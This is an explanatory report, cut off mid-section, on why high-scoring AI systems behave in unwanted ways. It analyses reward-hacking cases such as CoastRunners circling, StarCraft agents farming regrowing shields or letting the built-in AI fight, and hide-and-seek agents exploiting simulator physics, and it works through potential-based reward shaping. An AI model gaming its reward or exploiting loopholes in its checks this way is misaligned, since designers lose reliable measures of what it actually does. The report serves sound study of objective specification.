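# Unwanted behaviour in high-performing game-playing, face-recognition and diagnostic systems, and what it shows about specifying objectives

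## What high performance and unwanted behaviour mean here

Artificial intelligence systems match or beat skilled people at some tasks with an agreed measure of success. Programs win at chess and Go, face-recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person, and diagnostic systems look for disease in medical images. Some of these systems, and others built by the same methods, have also behaved in ways their designers did not want. A program that learned the racing game CoastRunners drove its boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race, and Go programs that beat professionals have lost to a simple attack. Researchers disagree about what went wrong in such cases and how much the cases prove, and both disagreements depend on where a system's behaviour comes from.

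### How a system gets its behaviour

Nearly all the systems discussed here use machine learning. Their programmers write a procedure that adjusts a model until it does well by some numerical standard, rather than writing out the behaviour themselves. A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The objective is the quantity that the procedure raises or lowers. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, describes training as gradually adjusting the parameters to make an error rate as small as possible or, in some settings, a reward as large as possible.

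Rewards belong to reinforcement learning. Here the system is an agent that acts in an environment, such as a game, again and again, and receives a number, the reward, according to how its actions turn out. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the robot's policy, the rule that takes the situation in front of the agent and returns an action. If r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second and so on up to step T, then in the simplest version training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

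J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go. The robot's conduct affects the search only through this sum. A scratched table lowers the sum only if somebody included a penalty for scratches.

A classifier instead learns its behaviour from labelled examples. In diagnosis, an example is a scan labelled with a doctor's finding or a laboratory test result; in face matching, it can be a pair of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people". Training adjusts the classifier's parameters so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. A classifier with enough parameters can memorise its examples, so low error on them proves little. Builders therefore hold back some labelled examples, called the test set, and count the classifier's errors on them after training. Published accuracy figures normally come from this count.

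The test set guards against memorising, but it can miss other faults. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, may both do well on the training data but give different answers on some other kind of case. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. If the test set comes from the same source as the training data, it will probably contain few cases on which the two disagree, so their accuracy will be nearly the same. The difference shows only under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training.

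### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot moving a mug to distinguish three things that are easily confused. The ideal specification is the designer's wish that the robot move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. She cannot put this wish into the machine directly, so she writes a mathematical expression that penalises slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place, and encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects. This expression is the design specification. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour. The division comes from Ortega and Maini (2018), and Shah and colleagues describe its parts as "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

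The designer's expression is a proxy, a measurable quantity that she uses in place of what she wants. For example, distance from other objects stands in for not breaking them. If the robot drops the mug from high above the right spot, the mug could break but still land in the right place, on time and well clear of everything else. The robot would then score perfectly on the expression. Behaviour that exploits such a gap between wishes and blueprint is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

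Suppose next that the designer adds a heavy penalty for breakage, but trains the robot only in a laboratory where the right place is always a white table. The robot may learn to take mugs to white surfaces. Nobody could tell in the laboratory, because every mug would arrive where it should. In a kitchen with a white stove, the robot would carry the mug to the stove, smoothly and without chipping it. The expression gave correct feedback on every training run, but the robot still learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, a gap between blueprint and behaviour in which the system stays competent but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. They exclude a robot that jams or flails, because it has also lost its competence. They also point out that behaviour does not identify a single goal. The laboratory runs fit "take the mug to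 the right place" and "take the mug to a white surface" equally well, and the robot has to be tested somewhere like the kitchen to distinguish them.

Rudner and Toner use "specification" to mean only the objective. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, also includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, and *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds the training algorithm. The wide sense is more useful here, so in this report a specification is everything that directs the system's behaviour: its objective, training data, environment and stated constraints. The laboratory with its one white table is then part of the specification, so we can say that the specification was defective in the stove incident although the objective was sound. Much apparent disagreement comes from treating "the objective was wrong" and "the specification was wrong" as the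 same diagnosis.

An imperfect proxy does not have to lead to unwanted behaviour. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has progressed most on tasks where a good-enough proxy is fairly easy to find. In image classification, "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" has served well in place of "classify any image correctly". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophe, makes the point more formally. Let Π be the set of available policies and Π_H the subset that is acceptable by the stated human and safety criteria. A difference between the written criterion and the human one matters only if the system ends up with a policy outside Π_H, and even a crude objective can select a policy inside it. A critic who finds a mismatch on paper therefore still has to show that the system behaves unacceptably.

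### Performance on a measure

In Go, high performance means winning matches. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In face matching, evaluators run a system on a fixed collection of photographs and count two kinds of error: pairs of different people that it declares a match, and pairs of the same person that it misses. The system's operators can reduce one kind of error, while increasing the other, by moving the threshold for declaring a match, so a single accuracy figure depends on a choice of threshold that it doesn't show. In diagnosis, researchers typically give the system and a group of doctors the same test cases and compare their answers with a reference diagnosis, such as a biopsy result or a panel's verdict.

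These are real achievements, each on a particular measure: a record against certain opponents, error rates on a certain collection of images, or agreement with certain labels. "Superhuman at Go" summarises a program's record, which doesn't establish how the program will play against an opponent unlike any it has met.

### Move 37

Behaviour can surprise everybody and still be what the designers wanted. The best-known example comes from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* describes a program with two neural networks (models built from layers of simple connected units). One, the policy network, selects the next move, and the other, the value network, predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained the program on thousands of games by expert players, then had it play thousands more against versions of itself, using reinforcement learning so that it learned from its mistakes.

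In the second game, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, and Go players learn early that it belongs on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one of the match commentators double-checked his screens for an error. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher, watched from London, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games to the room. Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that Baker stopped short at the move and that the group then spent an hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

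AlphaGo won the game. Silver credits the pattern that the move created in the middle of the board, and DeepMind calls the move pivotal. It is harder to say how much the move contributed to the win. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running report on the match, includes the view of Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional, that Lee lost because of his mistakes late in the game. The example holds however much the move contributed, because players who first took it for a blunder came to regard it as a good move, and by Silver's account it is now part of what Go players know.

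In the terms of the mug example, the wish and the blueprint agreed. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, the training rewarded winning, and the move helped it win. The move surprised spectators because they had expected the program to win the way a human would, which nobody had asked it to do.

Krakovna and colleagues compare move 37 with the behaviour of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. In both cases, trial and error found a high-scoring action that the designers had not thought of, and Dharna and colleagues attribute breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and move 37 on a single spectrum and concede that they have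 no objective way of telling such solutions apart. This seems right if it means that nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the behaviour alone. Calling a behaviour unwanted requires evidence of what the designers wanted, preferably from before they saw the result.

A plain error is a failure of performance, not a case of high performance going together with unwanted behaviour. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and Lee won, so AlphaGo did badly by its own measure. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a move is an error. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, but after AlphaGo had won, Hassabis said it could have been a creative and effective new move.

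### The argument from the cases

With these distinctions in place, the argument that people build on such cases can be set out in steps.

1. A system performs very well on a stated measure, often as well as skilled people or better.
2. The same system behaves, in some situation, in a way its designers did not want.
3. The measure does not rule the behaviour out: either the behaviour raises the score, or it occurs in situations that the score does not cover.
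4. Therefore high performance on a measure does not guarantee the behaviour the designers want.
5. When capability rises and the specification stays the same, the gap between measured performance and wanted behaviour grows.
6. Therefore rising capability by itself widens the gap.

Step 4 is the weak claim and step 6 is the strong claim. Capability here means how well a system can achieve a measured result, whether or not its designers approve of how it does so.

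The weak claim is that high performance does not guarantee that a system behaves as its designers want. A single case of a high-scoring system behaving otherwise is enough to establish this, if the case meets steps 1 to 3. The high score must be genuine, the behaviour must come from the system and not from, say, a broken camera, and the designers' wishes must be known. Further cases show how common unwanted behaviour is and what forms it takes, which may matter more in practice.

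Such cases can't establish the strong claim, however many there are, because each shows a system at only one level of capability and step 5 is about a trend. Supporting step 5 would require comparing weaker and stronger systems under the same objective, data and environment, and finding that the gap widens as capability increases. This is difficult because stronger systems usually come with changes in everything else. Rudner and Toner, for example, expect more advanced systems to be used in more complex environments and on more complex tasks. If the gap grew for that reason, the cause would be the harder tasks rather than capability "by itself".

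One argument for step 5 does not depend on the trend. Krakovna and colleagues reason that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer meant. This is plausible, since a robot that never discovers it can drop mugs from a height will have to set them down. But the argument applies only when the specification is already wrong, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. When the specification is right, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. As AlphaGo became more capable, it won more reliably, which is what DeepMind wanted. Taken alone, then, the mechanism supports a conditional version of the strong claim, that greater capability widens the gap between intended and actual behaviour when the specification is already faulty.

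The argument also leaves open why the unwanted behaviour occurred. There are four possible explanations. The objective may have been wrong, so that the system pursued something that differed from what its designers wanted. The objective may have been sound, but the system may have learned the wrong thing from it, typically a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers wanted the system to use. The problem may be the accuracy figure and how it is used, as when an average conceals large differences between groups of people, or when somebody relies on the figure under conditions that the test never included. Or these may be ordinary engineering faults, such as bugs and skipped checks, which every technical field encounters and repairs and which hold no special lesson about objectives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises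 tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction between them before blaming the objective. One incident can have more than one cause. For example, a robot that leaves mugs on a stove learned the wrong goal, but somebody also sent it into a kitchen without first testing it in one.

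## The view that the objective was wrong: game scores that reward the wrong play

The idea that unwanted behaviour comes from a wrong objective is older than any of the systems discussed here.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered a machine that plays war games. He argued that if the rules for victory do not match what we want for our country, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything we care about, including national survival. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns after making a broom carry water. In the paper's subtitle, he also warned that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, fast enough to baffle them.

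The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the idea more exactly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an outcome has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If we care about one of those, the solution may be very bad. For example, a van's route planner that counted minutes but not fuel would burn ten extra litres to save a second. AI Impacts, in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, reprints a longer passage in which Russell locates the problem in the ability to make high-quality decisions, and measures quality by the expected utility of the outcomes. By that measure, a system can make excellent decisions even if its utility function leaves out things people value.

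Krakovna and colleagues apply the view to machine learning. They attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that an agent that exploits a loophole is good news for someone developing algorithms, since it has found a new way to achieve the stated objective, but a problem for someone who wants Lego blocks stacked. In their analysis, the reward for the block-flipping arm should have required the red block's bottom face to be high, its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

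Krakovna introduced a public list of such cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She merged several existing lists and invited readers to submit more examples, as long as the behaviour was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. By 2020 the collection held about 60 examples. They show how varied the behaviour is, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the list leaves out agents that did what their designers wanted.

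If the objective was at fault in a particular case, the unwanted behaviour should score at least as well on it as the intended behaviour would have. If the unwanted behaviour scores worse, the agent either failed to find the best policy or learned something other than what the reward encouraged, and rewriting the objective may not help.

### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the first-hand account of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning algorithms played racing games. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score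 would go with finishing the race, and the agent trained on the score.

The targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three of them again and again, timing its movement to arrive just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not need to finish the course, and it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Clark and Amodei report that no boat could score as much by completing the course in the normal way.

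The second comparison matters more for the diagnosis, because human players might have scored lower through racing or through lack of skill. If circling scores higher than any normal run of the course, it was the better policy by the stated objective, and a better learning algorithm would not have returned the boat to the race. The researchers' intention was also on record before the result, since they had chosen the game as a test of racing.

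An invented example shows how such a reward can favour the wrong play. Suppose a boat race lasts 120 seconds, completing the course takes the full time, and the targets along it are worth 1,000 points in total. In a side pool, a boat can circle and collect 150 points every 8 seconds. Circling for the whole race scores (120 ÷ 8) × 150 = 2,250 points, so an agent that maximises points will circle. If the designer adds a bonus B for crossing the finishing line, finishing scores 1,000 + B, which is more than 2,250 only if B is greater than 1,250. The agent would therefore still circle with a bonus of 1,000, even though that equals the value of all the targets on the course.

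The necessary bonus also depends on how well the agent drives. If a more skilful agent completes each circle in 6 seconds, it makes 20 circles and earns 3,000 points, so the bonus must exceed 2,000. A designer who had settled on 1,300 after testing the slower agent would have seen the boat finish its races and had no reason to think the reward was still wrong.

### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a research benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one soldier or vehicle. The team has to defeat an enemy force controlled by the game's own program, but its reward comes mostly from damage along the way. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains that after each step all the agents receive the same reward, equal to the health and shield points the enemy has just lost. *Grounded Answers for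 Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) also lists bonuses of 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for killing all of them. The benchmark then rescales the points so that a complete victory should bring a total of 20.

Protoss units, which belong to one of the game's races, have shields that regenerate if nobody attacks them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had the chance to kill a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again.

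We can estimate how many points agents gain from each cycle of shield regrowth by using the unit values in *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). A stalker has 80 health points and 80 shield points, and a zealot has 100 and 50. Destroying an enemy force of two stalkers and three zealots once removes 2 × 160 + 3 × 150 = 770 points, and the bonuses add 5 × 10 + 200 = 250, which makes 1,020 points, or 20 after rescaling. Each time one stalker's shield regrows completely and the agents shoot it down again, they gain another 80 points, or about 1.6 after rescaling. *SMAClite* confirms that regrowth can raise the total above 20.

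A bonus for winning works less well here than in the boat race. The boat had to choose between circling and finishing, but the agents can collect both rewards by farming shields first and killing everyone afterwards. A larger bonus would make them more careful not to lose the battle, but it would not make them hurry as long as late points count as much as early ones.

*Growing Action Spaces* (2019) uses a more cautious reward for a StarCraft task. Its agents earn the share of the enemy's total health they remove, plus 4 times the share of enemy units they kill, plus 8 for winning. If health only goes down, the rewards for damage and kills add up to at most 1 + 4 = 5, which is always less than the reward for winning. With shields that grow back, that limit would hold only if the reward also subtracted the regrowth.

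Samvelyan's account has no figures for how often the agents did this or how many battles they won, so it is weaker evidence than the CoastRunners case. But the arithmetic leaves little doubt that the agents were rewarded for this behaviour.

### Dungeon explorers that stayed upstairs

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, or "ascend", a character must go down through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out. Death ends the game for good. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest to write or train a program that could ascend. The organisers ranked entries first by number of ascensions, then by median game score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the contest.

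This ranking encouraged caution. The contest gave each program a changing mixture of characters, some strong, like the Valkyrie, and some weak, like the Tourist. Keeping weak characters alive a little longer can raise the median score, which a brilliant game with a Valkyrie hardly changes. Some entries therefore stayed on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters, and some stopped playing once they had passed a certain score. Staying on the top levels probably added to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that does not explore runs out of food. The organisers concluded that many teams had put score ahead of getting deeper into the dungeon, and suggested that a future contest might count achievements along the way.

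Dharna and colleagues write that agents in the same contest learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters for points, but this overstates the role of learning. Hand-written bots took the top three places overall, and Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional. RAPH, the best entry that used a neural network, was among those that appear to have stayed on the first level. Its team used reinforcement learning only for fighting and wrote the exploration rules by hand, so the team probably chose to keep it there. People who want to win a contest also exploit its scoring, and the explanation is the same. The contest ranked entries by score, but its organisers wanted ascension.

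The entries were not high performers by human standards. The winning median of 5,300 was only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score, so the contest does little to support the weak claim. Unlike in the boat race, greater skill would bring score and goal closer together, at least for a while, because a program able to survive the lower levels would normally earn far more by going down than by staying up. In a sample of 20,000 human games that ended in ascension, the average score was 6.98 million. Score and goal would not match completely even then, because some experts deliberately keep their score low while ascending, and the lowest possible score with an ascension is 12,200. Researchers still train agents on the score. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), the reward in the main NetHack task is the change in score from one step to the next, but the main measure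 of the agent's progress is separate.

### AlphaGo's narrow wins

A program with the right objective can also disappoint onlookers. In May 2017 AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. A player who judges strength by the size of the lead would find this unimpressive, and might take some of the program's late moves for mistakes.

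AlphaGo did this because it maximised its chance of winning rather than its lead. Suppose one move near the end wins 99 games in 100, usually by half a point, and another wins 95 in 100, usually by 20 points. AlphaGo would choose the first, giving up nearly 20 points of territory for a win probability 4 percentage points higher, because its objective leaves out the margin of victory. The margin is an example of Russell's unmentioned variables.

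DeepMind, however, did not care about the margin. A win by half a point counts as much as any other under the rules of Go, so the narrow wins were not unwanted behaviour by the designers' standard. Leaving a variable out of the objective matters only if somebody wanted it to have a particular value. Narrow wins would be a fault, for example, in a program meant to teach students how to take as much territory as possible, and its designer would need to reward the margin instead.

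### Paying for progress without paying for loops

Designers often use a score because the outcome they want happens too rarely for an agent to learn from. In NetHack, as Dharna and colleagues point out, an agent rewarded only for ascension has nothing to learn from, because an untrained agent never ascends. The usual remedy is reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for steps that seem to lead towards the goal. These rewards can go wrong in the same way as the CoastRunners score, and researchers knew this well before 2016. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

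Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general repair a year later, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

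Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes t steps later counts γ^t times as much, so later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

To see what this does, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T, discounting each by the time it arrives:

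[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The term γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so does every other term in the middle. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. All that remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from shaping, so the best policy before shaping is still the best policy after it. Without discounting, an agent that leaves a state and returns to it earns Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 in shaping rewards on the way.

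Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short line of positions. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal at the end earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point each time, so an agent that can go on for ever scores more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a step back loses 4 points, 1 for the step and 3 for the drop in potential. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

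The same method would fix the invented boat race. The potential would be 1,000 times the fraction of the course that the boat has covered, falling to zero when the race ends, with no discounting. Circling in the side pool takes the boat forward and back, so it earns nothing overall. The shaping rewards add up to zero for every policy, so any separate reward for finishing, even one point, makes finishing the best choice. Without shaping, the finishing bonus had to exceed 1,250 points, and more for a better driver. In StarCraft, the equivalent change would be to deduct one point from the agents' reward for every point of shield that grows back.

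A NetHack reward equal to the change in score has the form of a difference of potentials, with the score as the potential and γ = 1, but it does not meet the condition on the final state. The agent keeps its points when it dies, so its total reward is the final score. To meet the condition, the agent would have to lose all its points when it died.

### What the repair asks of the designer

The guarantee protects whatever objective the designer started with, so she must already have a reward that expresses what she wants. This limits how far the theorem applies to CoastRunners. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were the game's own score, not an addition to a reward for finishing. Turning them into potential differences would have stopped the circling,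 but the boat would still have had no reason to finish until someone wrote a reward for finishing.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted cells that did not look dirty, and Osei added potential-based shaping to guide it towards dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes of training, the robot covered two patches and delivered nothing to the bin. The shaping did no harm, but it preserved an objective that did not favour delivering dirt over hiding it. A hand-written policy that hid dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and one that delivered it scored 23.9. The robot probably learned to hide dirt because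 hiding it takes one action, while delivering it takes a chain of correct moves.

Osei then added penalties for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. That result comes from one fixed layout, and the retraining also used more episodes and demonstrations of correct delivery, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement. Osei also had to know which tricks to penalise.

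Any potential is safe, but a poor one will not speed up learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the total reward an agent can still expect from each state if it plays perfectly. A designer who has not solved the task doesn't know this and has to estimate it. In one grid world where an attempted move worked 80 per cent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and such estimates substantially reduced learning time. For a boat, the distance along the course would be enough. NetHack is harder, since a good player may backtrack or enter a side branch of the dungeon, and depth alone would then be a poor measure of progress. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates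 of future reward include the potential. This helps to explain why a rough estimate is still safe, since the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

Clark and Amodei suggested ways to avoid writing the whole reward by hand. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could judge its behaviour during training, and a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling, though human judgement brings its own loopholes. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the point. They warned that an agent trained this way on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it has much more serious consequences.

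### Whether the designer is simply to blame

A natural objection is that these cases show little about AI. Somebody chose a bad reward, the agent maximised it, and the lesson is to choose a better one. This is partly right. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it was not racing, and the problem was already known. The circling bicycle had been reported 18 years before the boat went round its lagoon, and the theorem had been published 17 years before.

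But blaming the designer does not explain what the designer should have noticed. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had stood in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. They base this on judgement rather than an experiment, but the invented race supports it. If the side pool were wider and each circle took 20 seconds instead of 8, the boat could make only 6 circles and earn 900 points, less than the 1,000 for the course. The scoring rule would be the same, but an agent that maximised points would drive the course. A designer therefore could not tell from the rule alone whether a race was harmful.

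Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other shaping may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. In the wide version of the race, she would know that circling is slow, so plain points for targets would do no harm. The same points fail in the narrow version, so her mistake, if she makes one, is to assume that circling is slow without checking the track.

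In CoastRunners, no single person wrote the faulty specification. The game's makers chose a score for human players, who generally want to finish a race whether or not doing so earns points. OpenAI's researchers then used that score for an agent that had no such motive. They are responsible in the sense that they chose the reward and could have changed it. To see the problem in advance, however, they would have had to work out how many points a boat could earn on every possible route on that track.

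## Rules left unstated: simulators, learned models and human judges

The boat in CoastRunners earned its points in a way the game's makers had deliberately built in. In other cases, designers reward the right result but the agent reaches it by a method they never thought to rule out. A reward only ranks outcomes, while the environment determines which actions can bring them about. Children playing hide-and-seek don't need a rule against running to the next town, but a learning agent has only the limits that somebody has programmed.

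### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play this game. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a space with walls, boxes and two ramps. MuJoCo, a physics engine, calculated how everything moved and collided. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

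This objective is hard to fault, since staying out of sight is the point of hide-and-seek. The researchers gave no reward for handling objects, because they wanted to see whether competition alone would teach the agents to use tools.

In early versions the space had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers so that nobody saw them and they collected the full reward. They write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the project's findings, says it happened rarely. The researchers put walls around the space and added a reward of −10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

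The penalty works only if it applies often enough. After the preparation phase 144 steps remain, so hiders who stay unseen earn 144 points. A single 10-point penalty would leave them with 134, and running away would still be worthwhile. Presumably the agents lost 10 points at every step they spent outside. An unseen hider outside the boundary then receives 1 − 10 = −9 per step, while a hider seen inside it receives −1, so leaving is always worse than staying.

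Inside the boundary, the teams developed strategies and counter-strategies. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them into a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after this. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter, a strategy the researchers call box surfing.

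Box surfing depends on a fault in the simulated physics. A person standing on a crate cannot move it across the floor by pulling steadily on it, because her feet push the crate back as hard as her hands pull it forward. The simulated agents moved by applying a force directly to themselves, without pushing off anything, and the simulator allowed this whether or not they were on the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it and moved forward therefore took the box along. The missing rule, that an agent must push against something to move, makes no visible difference when the agent is on the floor, which may be why nobody noticed its absence.

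The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. This only partly worked, and their reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The agents also found faults in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI remarks in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

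It is less clear that the designers disliked all this. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing and found it exciting. But the paper lists surfing and running away with boxes among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. These reactions are compatible because the researchers hoped for the kind of skills people use in the physical world. They could welcome the seekers' use of a box as a tool and still regret that it relied on an impossible force. Surfing therefore supports the weak claim less strongly than the circling boat does, since the boat never finished its race. Surfing also shows how long a loophole can remain hidden, because the seekers had not yet started surfing at 110 million games, when the researchers thought they had seen the last strategy.

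Agents can exploit an unstated rule even when the software has no fault. In a variation of the game, the seekers earned points by collecting 50 pellets of food, and the hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The physics worked properly, but nobody had thought to forbid moving the other team before play began.

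### Leaving the battle to another program

Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft benchmark in which agents farmed regenerating shields, told Dharna and colleagues about a different problem that arose in its first experiments. The team was training agents without reward shaping, so the reward presumably depended only on winning. The reward rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

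Watching the battles revealed that the agents had learned to run outside the area in which the benchmark controlled the soldiers. There, control returned to StarCraft II's own program for computer players, which is fairly competent. That program then fought the battle, and the agents received the reward.

The researchers wanted the agents to learn to control an army. Rewarding wins was a reasonable way to specify this as long as only the agents could win the battles, but the researchers had not made sure of that. They fixed the fault by changing how the benchmark treated its boundary, so that the built-in program no longer took over. Foerster gives no figures for how often the agents won this way, but his account shows that someone had to look at the battles to tell whether the agents or the built-in program was fighting, because the reward could rise in either case.

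### A game inside a neural network

People wrote the simulators in these cases and could in principle find the faulty lines of code. Some researchers instead train a neural network to imitate a game and then train the agent inside the imitation, which can take much less computation to run. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *World Models* (2018) with a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, which the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

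Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned from these recordings to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict, from the current list and the player's action, the next list and whether the player would die. Together the networks formed a playable imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this imitation to survive as long as possible.

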